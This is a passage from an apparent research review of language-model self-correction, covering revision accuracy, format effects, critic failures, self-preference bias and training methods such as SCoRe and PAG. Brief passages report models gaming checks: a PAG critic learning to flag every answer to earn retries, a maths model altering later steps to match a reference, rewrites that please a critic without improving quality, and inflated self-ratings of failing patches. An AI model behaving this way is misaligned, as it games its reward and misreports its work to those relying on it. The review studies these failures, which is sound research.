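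Without the answer key, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed so many right answers to wrong ones on the same test that its accuracy almost halved. The wrong options often look plausible, and the review prompt was an instruction to find problems with the answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three other prompts, including one stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. With these prompts, GPT-4-Turbo answered only one to three fewer of 200 GSM8K questions correctly after two rounds of review, a drop that could be chance. Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% with the same prompts. The evidence that review without the key lowers accuracy is strong for the weaker models of 2023 but weak for the strongest one tested.

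The study also included two comparisons that earlier work lacked. Three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo debated arithmetic problems for two rounds, writing nine answers in all, and reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

The other comparison used constrained generation, the task that produced most of Self-Refine's automatically scored gain. The original first prompt did not clearly ask the model to include every concept, while the feedback prompt told it to look for missing ones. With those prompts, the loop raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts. Coverage rose to 81.8% in a single call, and applying the loop afterwards lowered it to 75.1%.

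In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier work had shown a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks. They found that correction works with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples), and that a few tasks suit it unusually well. They also separated two claims that papers had often treated as one: that a model can correct an answer using only its own abilities, and that outside information can improve on the best first answer the model could have given.

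### A broader test in 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) examines which tasks suit self-correction. Its experiments cover five models and seven test sets. The models revise each draft once, without outside feedback.

The clearest success was on satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and the model must set every variable so that all the clauses hold. SAT resembles planning in that one false clause makes the whole answer wrong, but checking is much simpler than in Blocksworld or travel planning because the critic only has to look up a few values for each clause.

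The other columns in the table cover BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 17.0 → 25.7% | 27.8 → 26.5% | 9.5 → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 28.8 → 31.9% | 35.0 → 34.5% | 11.0 → 13.5% |
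| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 35.3 → 47.0% | 39.0 → 42.8% | 13.5 → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 38.2 → 43.4% | 42.0 → 47.8% | 16.5 → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 34.2 → 35.4% |

"Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview partway through.

On SAT, revision rarely turned right answers into wrong ones. The highest rate was 2.1% of all problems, for Mistral Large, or about 6% of its right answers. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers and lost almost none of its right ones. Revision did more harm on multiple-choice reasoning. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong, the same rates as in the earlier worked example of 1,000 plans. Its accuracy barely changed.

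The SAT result may overstate the benefit of a second pass for two reasons. The researchers kept new facts out of the revision prompt, but it told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. A checking procedure made a large difference in Blocksworld, so adding the same instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the gain. The researchers also didn't compare revision with plain sampling, so making a second independent attempt and using the same check to choose between the two might have worked as well.

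The remaining test sets are word games. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues on reflection, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The paper attributes this to over-revision, in which a model replaces good answers along with bad ones. But frequent changes alone can't explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Claude Haiku's new clues must also have been worse than its old ones on average.

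### When a repaired format looks like a corrected answer

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text, and the program marks the response wrong if it finds none. If a model works out the right answer but reaches its length limit before stating it, then states it in the second pass, the score rises as if the model had corrected a mistake.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) measures how often this happens. It splits the change in accuracy after revision into two parts. The first comes from questions where the program could read both the original and revised answers, so the score could change only if the answer did. The second comes from answers that became readable or stopped being readable.

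| Model and test (2026) | Total change | From different answers | From format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 points | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA is a set of short factual questions. On MMLU, almost none of the apparent correction came from models actually changing their answers. The 2B model seemed to gain 8 points, but its actual changes turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

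Format can also make revision look more harmful than it is. Revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points when the prompts often caused the revised answer to run out of space. After the researchers fixed the prompts, revision appeared to raise the score by 1.0 point. Format accounted for almost all of both changes.

An unreadable first answer might also contain a mistake that the second pass corrects. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text the model had already written and forced the model to end it with a readable answer. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the six cases in which at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, forcing a readable ending closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to different answers. What remains could be real correction, or the forced ending could itself have helped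 the model.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed apparent gains of 8.0 to 27.5 points, but changing the answers added nothing on balance in any of the five tests. This evidence is weaker because the program could not read 22% to 49% of the first answers and data collection for Hy3 ended early.

These results update Huang and colleagues' 2023 finding that models often changed right answers to wrong ones. In the 2026 experiments, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most tests other than trivia and code, so the second pass made little difference there.

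Some of the SAT and BBEH gains may also come from format repair. Both tasks required answers in a fixed form, and the paper doesn't report how many first answers failed to follow it. An open answer is easier to put in the wrong form than a single letter, which may be one reason every model improved on BBEH's open questions while only two clearly improved on its multiple-choice questions. Planning experiments have the same problem, since VAL can't check a plan that isn't in the required notation.

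### What a second pass needs

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that average gains across the 23 tasks in BBEH tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and when the task took more reasoning (0.54). A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while movie recommendations lost 4.3.

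The correlations call for caution because two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the properties. Their ratings agreed closely, but that may reflect shared preferences. The correlation with verifiability also varied by model, from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. The house puzzles, which gained the most, were rated only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, while a bracket-matching task rated 83 gained 3.1 points.

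Gemini 3 Pro had little room to improve, with only 3% of the SAT problems left to fix. Chen and colleagues found that selective revision could add little for their models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Choosing the better of the first and revised answers every time would have gained at most about 3.6 points over always revising or never revising, because the models changed too few answers for a better critic to add more.

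**A second pass needs a competent model.** Madaan and colleagues tried their loop with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. It could not follow the feedback format, and when given correct feedback from outside, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation. Shinn and colleagues found no gain with StarChat-beta, also an open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without reflection. More recently, the small 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5 did change their readable answers, by up to 20% on one test, but the changes lowered accuracy in five of six tests.

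A second pass is more likely to help when it overturns few right answers, but a gain in accuracy can hide a high overturn rate. On 200 HLE questions, DeepSeek V3.1 overturned 17 of its 27 right answers and repaired 30 of its 173 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. If it had started at 50% with the same two rates, its accuracy would have fallen to about 27%.

Revising only when the model has low confidence in its answer has had mixed results. Li and colleagues reported that a prompt telling GPT-3.5 to keep any answer it was confident about, followed by a final decision between conflicting answers, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2%. They also used a numerical confidence score to decide when to revise. In the most promising case, Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA, a rule fixed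 in advance gained half a point on unseen questions but did no better than revising the same share of answers at random.

In Self-Refine, the first round of revision brought the largest gains. Averaged over the three models, coverage in constrained generation rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7% over three rounds, and code optimisation gained 5.0 points in the first round and 1.8 in the next two together. Extra rounds can also add to the harm when revision hurts. When GPT-4 revised its GSM8K answers without the answer key, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Reflexion's household agent kept improving over 12 retries, but the game gave it new information each time.

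Later rounds can also improve one quality while worsening another. Madaan and colleagues saw this with acronyms, so they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to select an output. This protects a good early draft only if the scores are sound. Repeated rewriting for a higher score may produce text that suits the critic but not the reader. Pan and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, with the critic's scores rising over the rounds while quality did not. There is little room for this problem when a program adds up an itinerary's total cost, but much more when a model rates how relaxing the trip would be.

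## Experiments that isolate why the critic fails

A critic might miss an error because it can't recognise it, because it is lenient towards its own work, because the plan is too long, or because the prompt forces its answer into an unhelpful form. Each cause needs a different remedy, but researchers can't identify the cause from a loop's final pass rate, so several experiments have changed one condition at a time. Most of them used arithmetic, logic puzzles or code, so applying their results to an itinerary needs some justification.

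### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, 2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of problem, including sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the five, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the bracket problems.

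Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it was right on only 52.9% of the solutions even when it judged one step at a time.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first error was in its solution. PaLM 2 kept everything before that step, wrote a different version of the step, and continued to the end. In a control condition, it did the same from a random step.

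| Task (PaLM 2, 2023) | Wrong-to-right, true location | Wrong-to-right, random location | Right-to-wrong, true location | Right-to-wrong, random location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

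Telling PaLM 2 the true location of its first error multiplied the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by 1.7 to 3.5, so finding the error was an obstacle. But even then, it failed to correct 56% to 82% of its wrong answers. The paper's conclusion that models can correct errors once they know the location therefore holds in only a minority of cases.

The right-to-wrong rates come from small samples, mostly 45 solutions per task. They are above zero because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

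The result fits Blocksworld, where GPT-4 repaired most of its plans once VAL had identified the fault, but it fits itineraries less well. A wrong step in a word sort has a definite position, whereas the €415 trip to Salzburg is over budget even though no single booking is wrong, so the critic has no specific location to report. In Chen and colleagues' travel experiment, many plans stayed broken even when the feedback was accurate. For constraints that span a whole trip, fixing the plan seems to be a separate obstacle from finding the error.

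### Critics that already have the answer

If a critic fails only because it can't solve the problem itself, showing it the solution should help a great deal. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by asking six models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions to maths problems. The models were tested on one set of 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and another of 2,077 solutions to harder ones.

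The models saw one of three things: no correct solution, a reference solution, or an adapted solution, which the model made by first rewriting the reference to follow the student's own method.

| Model | Grade school: none | Reference | Adapted | Harder: none | Reference | Adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
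| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Random guess | 18.3% | – | – | 9.5% | – | – |

The reference solution helped most models, but even the best of them missed more than a third of the errors in grade-school work. Llama 3.1 405B can solve 96.8% of such problems, so it didn't lack the arithmetic skill. Across the models, skill at solving problems was only weakly related to skill at finding errors in someone else's attempt.

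An adapted solution often helped more than the reference solution because its steps lined up with the student's. This matters for travel planning, where two valid itineraries for the same request may have different hotels, trains and cities. A critic that compared a draft with a valid plan would find many differences, most of which wouldn't be errors.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems, often left the student's first error in place when it wrote the adapted solution, and changed later steps until the final answer matched the reference. If a model revising a travel plan only needed to reach a given total, it could similarly change a price instead of the hotel.

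Small models struggle to write useful criticism even when they are given the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic. Each model saw its wrong answer, its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that didn't give the answer away. The same model then tried the question again with the hint.

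Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Many hints were too general, self-contradictory or without useful content, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its error when it has the answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer.

Only wrong answers got a second attempt, so the procedure couldn't make any right answers wrong. A second attempt without hints would also have corrected some answers, so the hints probably contributed less than 4.4 points. However, the same small model also had to use the hints, so some failures may be due to poor revision rather than poor hints. The result is weak evidence about large models, which can write much better criticism.

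### Whose error the model thinks it is

A model may be able to recognise an error and still fail to correct it in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in correction had to come from where the error appeared.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of a model's correcting ability that disappears when the error appears to be its own:

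blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the model's error)/(accuracy with the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error but 30% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could evidently correct many of the errors but tended to continue without checking. Tsui traces this to training data. In five common training sets, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while in two sets written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. After Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

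Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On problems with planted arithmetic errors, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when the error seemed to be its own and 88.9% when it seemed to be the user's.

The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for a self-feedback loop, because it measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked, while a critic's prompt explicitly asks for a check. The errors behind that figure were also planted. Tsui separately tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helped with only a small share of natural errors, and the other misses may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge.

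*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when models were asked directly for a verdict. The models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran tests to see which ones worked.

The model rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs when each patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The bias mostly raised the ratings of failing patches, so a self-feedback loop would accept more of them.

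The effect appeared only when the patch was in one of the model's own turns, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Telling the model that it had written the patch was not enough. More reasoning did not consistently help. This is consistent with Tsui's result for reasoning models, because a model can correct an error while working and still rate its finished work too generously.

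The effect should carry over to plans because it depends more on the layout of the conversation than on the task. An agent that writes an itinerary and approves it in the same conversation is at greater risk than one that sends the plan to a new call. However, Khullar and colleagues' fresh-context critics were excellent at judging patches, and critics of itineraries may be much worse even with a fresh context.

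### What a fresh session changes

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews done in the same session that produced a text with reviews done in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and reviewed them under four conditions. Precision is the share of the reviewer's complaints that matched a planted error. F1 is an average of precision and the share of planted errors found, weighted towards the lower of the two.

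| Review | Planted errors found | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The model did not find more errors in a fresh session. It made fewer complaints that matched no error, 3.1 per text compared with 4.2, but the overall difference in F1 could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The evidence is stronger that a fresh review did better than a second pass in the old session (p = 0.004). In the second pass, the model could see its first review and mostly added unmatched complaints.

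The evidence is weak for several reasons. The paper isn't peer reviewed, and the reviewing records don't include the model's raw output. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review significant. Some unmatched complaints may also have been about real faults that nobody had planted.

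The text-only condition won't work for itineraries, because a critic can't check a budget it hasn't seen. The closest alternative is a new session that includes the original request, where the critic found fewer errors than in the old session. The difference between the new sessions with and without the request fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), so it's unclear whether the request distracted the critic.

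### A preference for familiar text

Another possible cause is that models are biased towards their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rated their own text above text that human judges considered equally good. This preference grew in proportion to a model's ability to recognise its own output, an ability that training could strengthen.

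A model may not need to recognize its own text to favor it, though. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated text higher than people did when the text was predictable to the model, whether or not the model had written it. A model's own text tends to be predictable to it, so a preference for familiar wording would look like a preference for its own text. If this explanation is right, hiding the author's identity wouldn't remove the bias.

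Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, showed that earlier studies had probably overstated self-preference, a judge model's bias toward its own answers. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may be biased, or it may be unable to tell which is right. To separate the two, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

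They reran four studies, including the 2024 one on self-recognition, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Results for a family of Qwen2.5 models on open-ended requests show how much the correction matters:

| Qwen2.5 model | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
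| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model chose its own worse answer about half the time, but it chose another model's worse answer just as often, so it was close to guessing. The larger models made fewer such mistakes, but a larger share of them came from self-preference. If this pattern holds for newer models, better critics might make fewer errors but be more partial to their own work, though the table covers only one model family on one test.

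In these studies, a judge chooses between two answers, whereas a plan critic usually checks one plan against stated constraints. Self-preference could matter more in loops where the model picks its best draft.

### Length and irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues also tested how the amount of reference material affected the planner. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write itineraries from either all the material or a version with the irrelevant entries removed.

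| Material (GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2024) | Examples in prompt | Final pass rate, 180 validation requests | Final pass rate, 1,000 test requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Trimmed | 0 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Full | 1 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Trimmed | 1 | 7.2% | 4.9% |

The improvement appears in both sets of requests, with and without an example plan, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Trimming also reduced how often the model used places that weren't in the material. On the test requests without an example, this hallucination rate fell from 61.1% to 49.8%.

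Worked examples also make a prompt longer, but adding two helped. With trimmed material, the test pass rate rose from 2.7% without examples to 6.5% with two. With five, it fell to 5.6%, and the hallucination rate rose from 44.3% to 53.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra example plans distracted the model.

The experiment measured planning, so its relevance to criticism is an inference. A critic has to look up the same prices and minimum stays in the same material and also read the plan, so irrelevant entries would probably cause it similar trouble. It's also unclear whether the problem was the length of the text or the many plausible but wrong entries. Padding the prompt with unrelated text would help separate the two.

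The scores that Tyen and colleagues report for GPT-4 give more direct evidence, because their tasks had solutions of different lengths:

| Task | Average steps | Error located, whole solution at once | Error located, one step at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7% | 67.7% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0% | 44.3% |
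| Brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 44.3% |

GPT-4 did worst on the longest solutions when it judged each one as a whole, but when it judged one step at a time, it did about as well on 24-step bracket problems as on five-step arithmetic. This suggests that length hurts a critic mainly when it has to judge the whole solution at once. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the two bracket scores come from different samples. A longer solution also has more steps to choose from, so the exact one is harder to pick.

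Asking models to judge each step separately can make them fault error-free solutions more often. Tyen and colleagues found that these mistakes increased as the prompts required more output, and they suggest that each extra judgement is another chance to make one. Having GPT-4 reason before each judgement raised its score on tracking objects from 65.3% to 90.7%, but lowered its score on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%.

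GPT-4o's lower raw score on Srivatsa and colleagues' harder problems is poor evidence that longer solutions made it a worse critic. They suggest length as a likely reason for the lower scores on these problems, whose solutions averaged 13.3 steps compared with 5.9 for the easier ones. But the mathematics was also harder, and a random guess was about half as likely to be right. Relative to random guessing, GPT-4o did better on the long solutions, scoring four times the random rate compared with three times on the short ones.

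Step-by-step checking also suits some constraints better than others. A critic that judges each booking alone could approve every part of an unaffordable trip.

### When a fixed format gets in the way

Developers often make a critic fill in a form so that a program can read the result. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested whether a form also improves the criticism. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After each failure, it wrote either a free-text or a structured reflection and tried again, for up to five attempts.

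The structured reflection had to name one of five error types and give a rule for correcting it. The types were looking in the wrong place, failing to connect two facts, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong inference, and giving the right answer in the wrong format. Software blocked any word that would have broken the reflection's required format.

On 100 questions, accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the form. The form turned 23 successes into failures and 11 failures into successes, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model attributed the failure to the format of its answer, and on 58 questions it made the same formatting error on every attempt.

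Zhou argues that satisfying the form left the model with less capacity for finding deeper errors, but other explanations are possible. Strict answer matching counted small differences in wording as failures, so some of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct. The list of error types also gave the model an easy option, and repeating the experiment without it would show how much it mattered. Zhou chose the questions according to how the free-text version had done on them, which may have favoured that version. A program with the correct answers flagged the model's failures, so this wasn't intrinsic self-correction.

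The structure of the critique can also help. Bohnet and colleagues' three-step procedure required the critic to check before giving a verdict, whereas Zhou's form required a label and a rule, which a model can supply without checking anything. For an itinerary, a form with fields for each price and the running total would probably be safer than one with only a pass/fail field for the budget constraint.

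### Which causes a separate critic would remove

When a model critiques its plan in a separate call, it no longer sees the conversation in which it wrote the plan. The best evidence that this matters comes from Khullar and colleagues, because their models judged their own work and tests determined whether that work was right. A new call doesn't change what the model knows, so errors it can't recognise would remain. Most errors seem to be of this kind, since Tsui's models caught few natural errors when the errors appeared to come from a user.

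*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up experiment on the same 30 texts and 150 planted errors, gives a rough estimate of how much the errors found by two critics overlap when both are the same model. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The errors found also overlapped more between reviews by the same model (52.2%) than between reviews by different models (37% to 46%).

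The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A different critic therefore helps only if it is also capable. This paper isn't peer reviewed either, and it has the same weaknesses as the earlier records.

Of these causes, difficulty in locating errors has the strongest evidence, at least for reasoning problems and models up to 2025. A separate critic running the same model would have the same difficulty. It would probably also share the preference for predictable text, because both critics would find the same text predictable, though the effect of this preference on checking hard constraints is unproven. Long material and badly designed forms are plausible causes of failure in travel planning. A separate critic would help with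 length only if irrelevant material were left out of its input, and with format only if someone changed the form.

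## Training models to critique and revise

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models told to check a plan, with no special training in criticism. Tsui reduced a small model's blind spot by training it on text containing corrections, so part of the weakness may come from a lack of such training. Other researchers have trained models to criticise and revise, and what the models learned depended heavily on what the training rewarded.

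### Training a planner on feedback

After their refinement experiment on itineraries, Chen and colleagues ran one on training. TravelPlanner's training set has only 45 requests with human-written plans, so they had a model write hundreds more plans for each request and checked each one against the benchmark's rules. This gave them 14,800 examples, each containing the reference material, the request, the feedback from the check and the plan, in that order.

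From these examples, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, learned to write plans that matched the feedback above them, good or bad. When using the trained model, Chen and colleagues always put "all-success" feedback in the prompt, which steered the model towards the kind of plan that had earned such feedback. They called the method feedback-aware fine-tuning.

| Llama-3-8B (2024), 180 requests | Met all commonsense constraints | Met all hard constraints | Final pass rate |
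| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written plans | 11.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Feedback-aware fine-tuning | 28.9% | 15.0% | 8.3% |

The last two pass rates correspond to 7 and 15 valid plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of plans that met every commonsense constraint rose from 20 to 52, which chance can't easily explain.

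It's unclear how much the feedback contributed, because ordinary fine-tuning used 45 examples and the new method used 14,800. Training on the same 14,800 plans without feedback, or on only the valid ones, would have separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of more data.

The method also trains Llama-3-8B to plan better but not to critique plans, because the feedback was always part of its input. The same examples could train a critic if the model were given the plan and had to predict the rule-based feedback, but Chen and colleagues don't describe such an experiment.

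### SCoRe and the reward for improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains why fine-tuning a model on wrong answers followed by right ones, the obvious way to teach correction, falls short. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model answered, was told to fix any error there might be, and answered again. The last two columns of the table convert the paper's figures into shares of the wrong and right first answers.

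| Training (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024) | First answer | Second answer | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, with pairs of right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
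| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on successful corrections left the model as likely as before to change a right answer to a wrong one, probably because every training example changed the answer. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right to the other training set, the model stopped correcting anything.

Kumar and colleagues identify two problems with training a model on examples of corrections. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. In one test, the trained model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of old answers while getting worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model may learn to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it.

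Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model is trained on its own current answers. The model writes an answer, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. But ordinary reinforcement learning still led the model to repeat its earlier answer, because on the training problems it could get as much reward for repeating a right answer as for correcting a wrong one.

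SCoRe, a method Kumar and colleagues developed, trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. This penalty keeps the first answers as flawed as before, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the second.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for the second answer is then

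r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs α.

The rewards came from answer keys for MATH and from test cases for programming problems. After training, the model corrected itself without either.

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The untrained model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers, but the trained model's rose by 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

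The benefit is even smaller compared with a model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers. That model scored 61.8% on its first attempt, while SCoRe scored 64.4% after two attempts, a difference of 13 right answers on the 500 test problems.

Training improved repair more clearly on code. After Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on MBPP, its HumanEval accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first program to 64.6% on the second. The untrained model's accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 56.7%. Training nearly doubled the wrong-to-right rate, from 17% to 32%.

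SCoRe also did well against plain sampling, a comparison missing from most of the planning experiments. Generating 32 solutions per maths problem and choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and one correction of each raised it by 10.5.

### Later methods

A model trained with SCoRe always writes a second answer, even when the first is right. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge its first answer and write another only if it judges the first wrong. *PAG* uses an answer key to reward the model for both correct answers and accurate verdicts.

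The researchers had to keep the reward for judging an answer separate from the reward for revising it successfully. When they let the revision reward also count towards the verdict, the critic learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict always led to another attempt.

With separate rewards, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own MATH answers rose from 47.5% to 90.7%. The trained critic recognised 94.2% of right answers and 76.4% of wrong ones, compared with 57.8% and 14.3% before training. Some of this improvement probably came from learning to give verdicts in a readable format. If all the untrained critic's verdicts had been readable, it would have approved 86% of wrong answers but only 58% of right ones, which is unlikely even for a poor critic.

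Although the critic was much better, revising all the answers it flagged raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.3%. Based on the figures, about 197 of every 1,000 first answers were wrong, and the critic flagged about 150 of these along with 47 correct ones. The reviser had become the main obstacle, as it was when GPT-4-Turbo received accurate feedback on itineraries.

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) drops the explicit verdict. Training alternates between solving a batch of maths problems and revising one solution to each, and both steps use the same reward, based on the answer key. The revision prompt doesn't reveal whether the solution is right.

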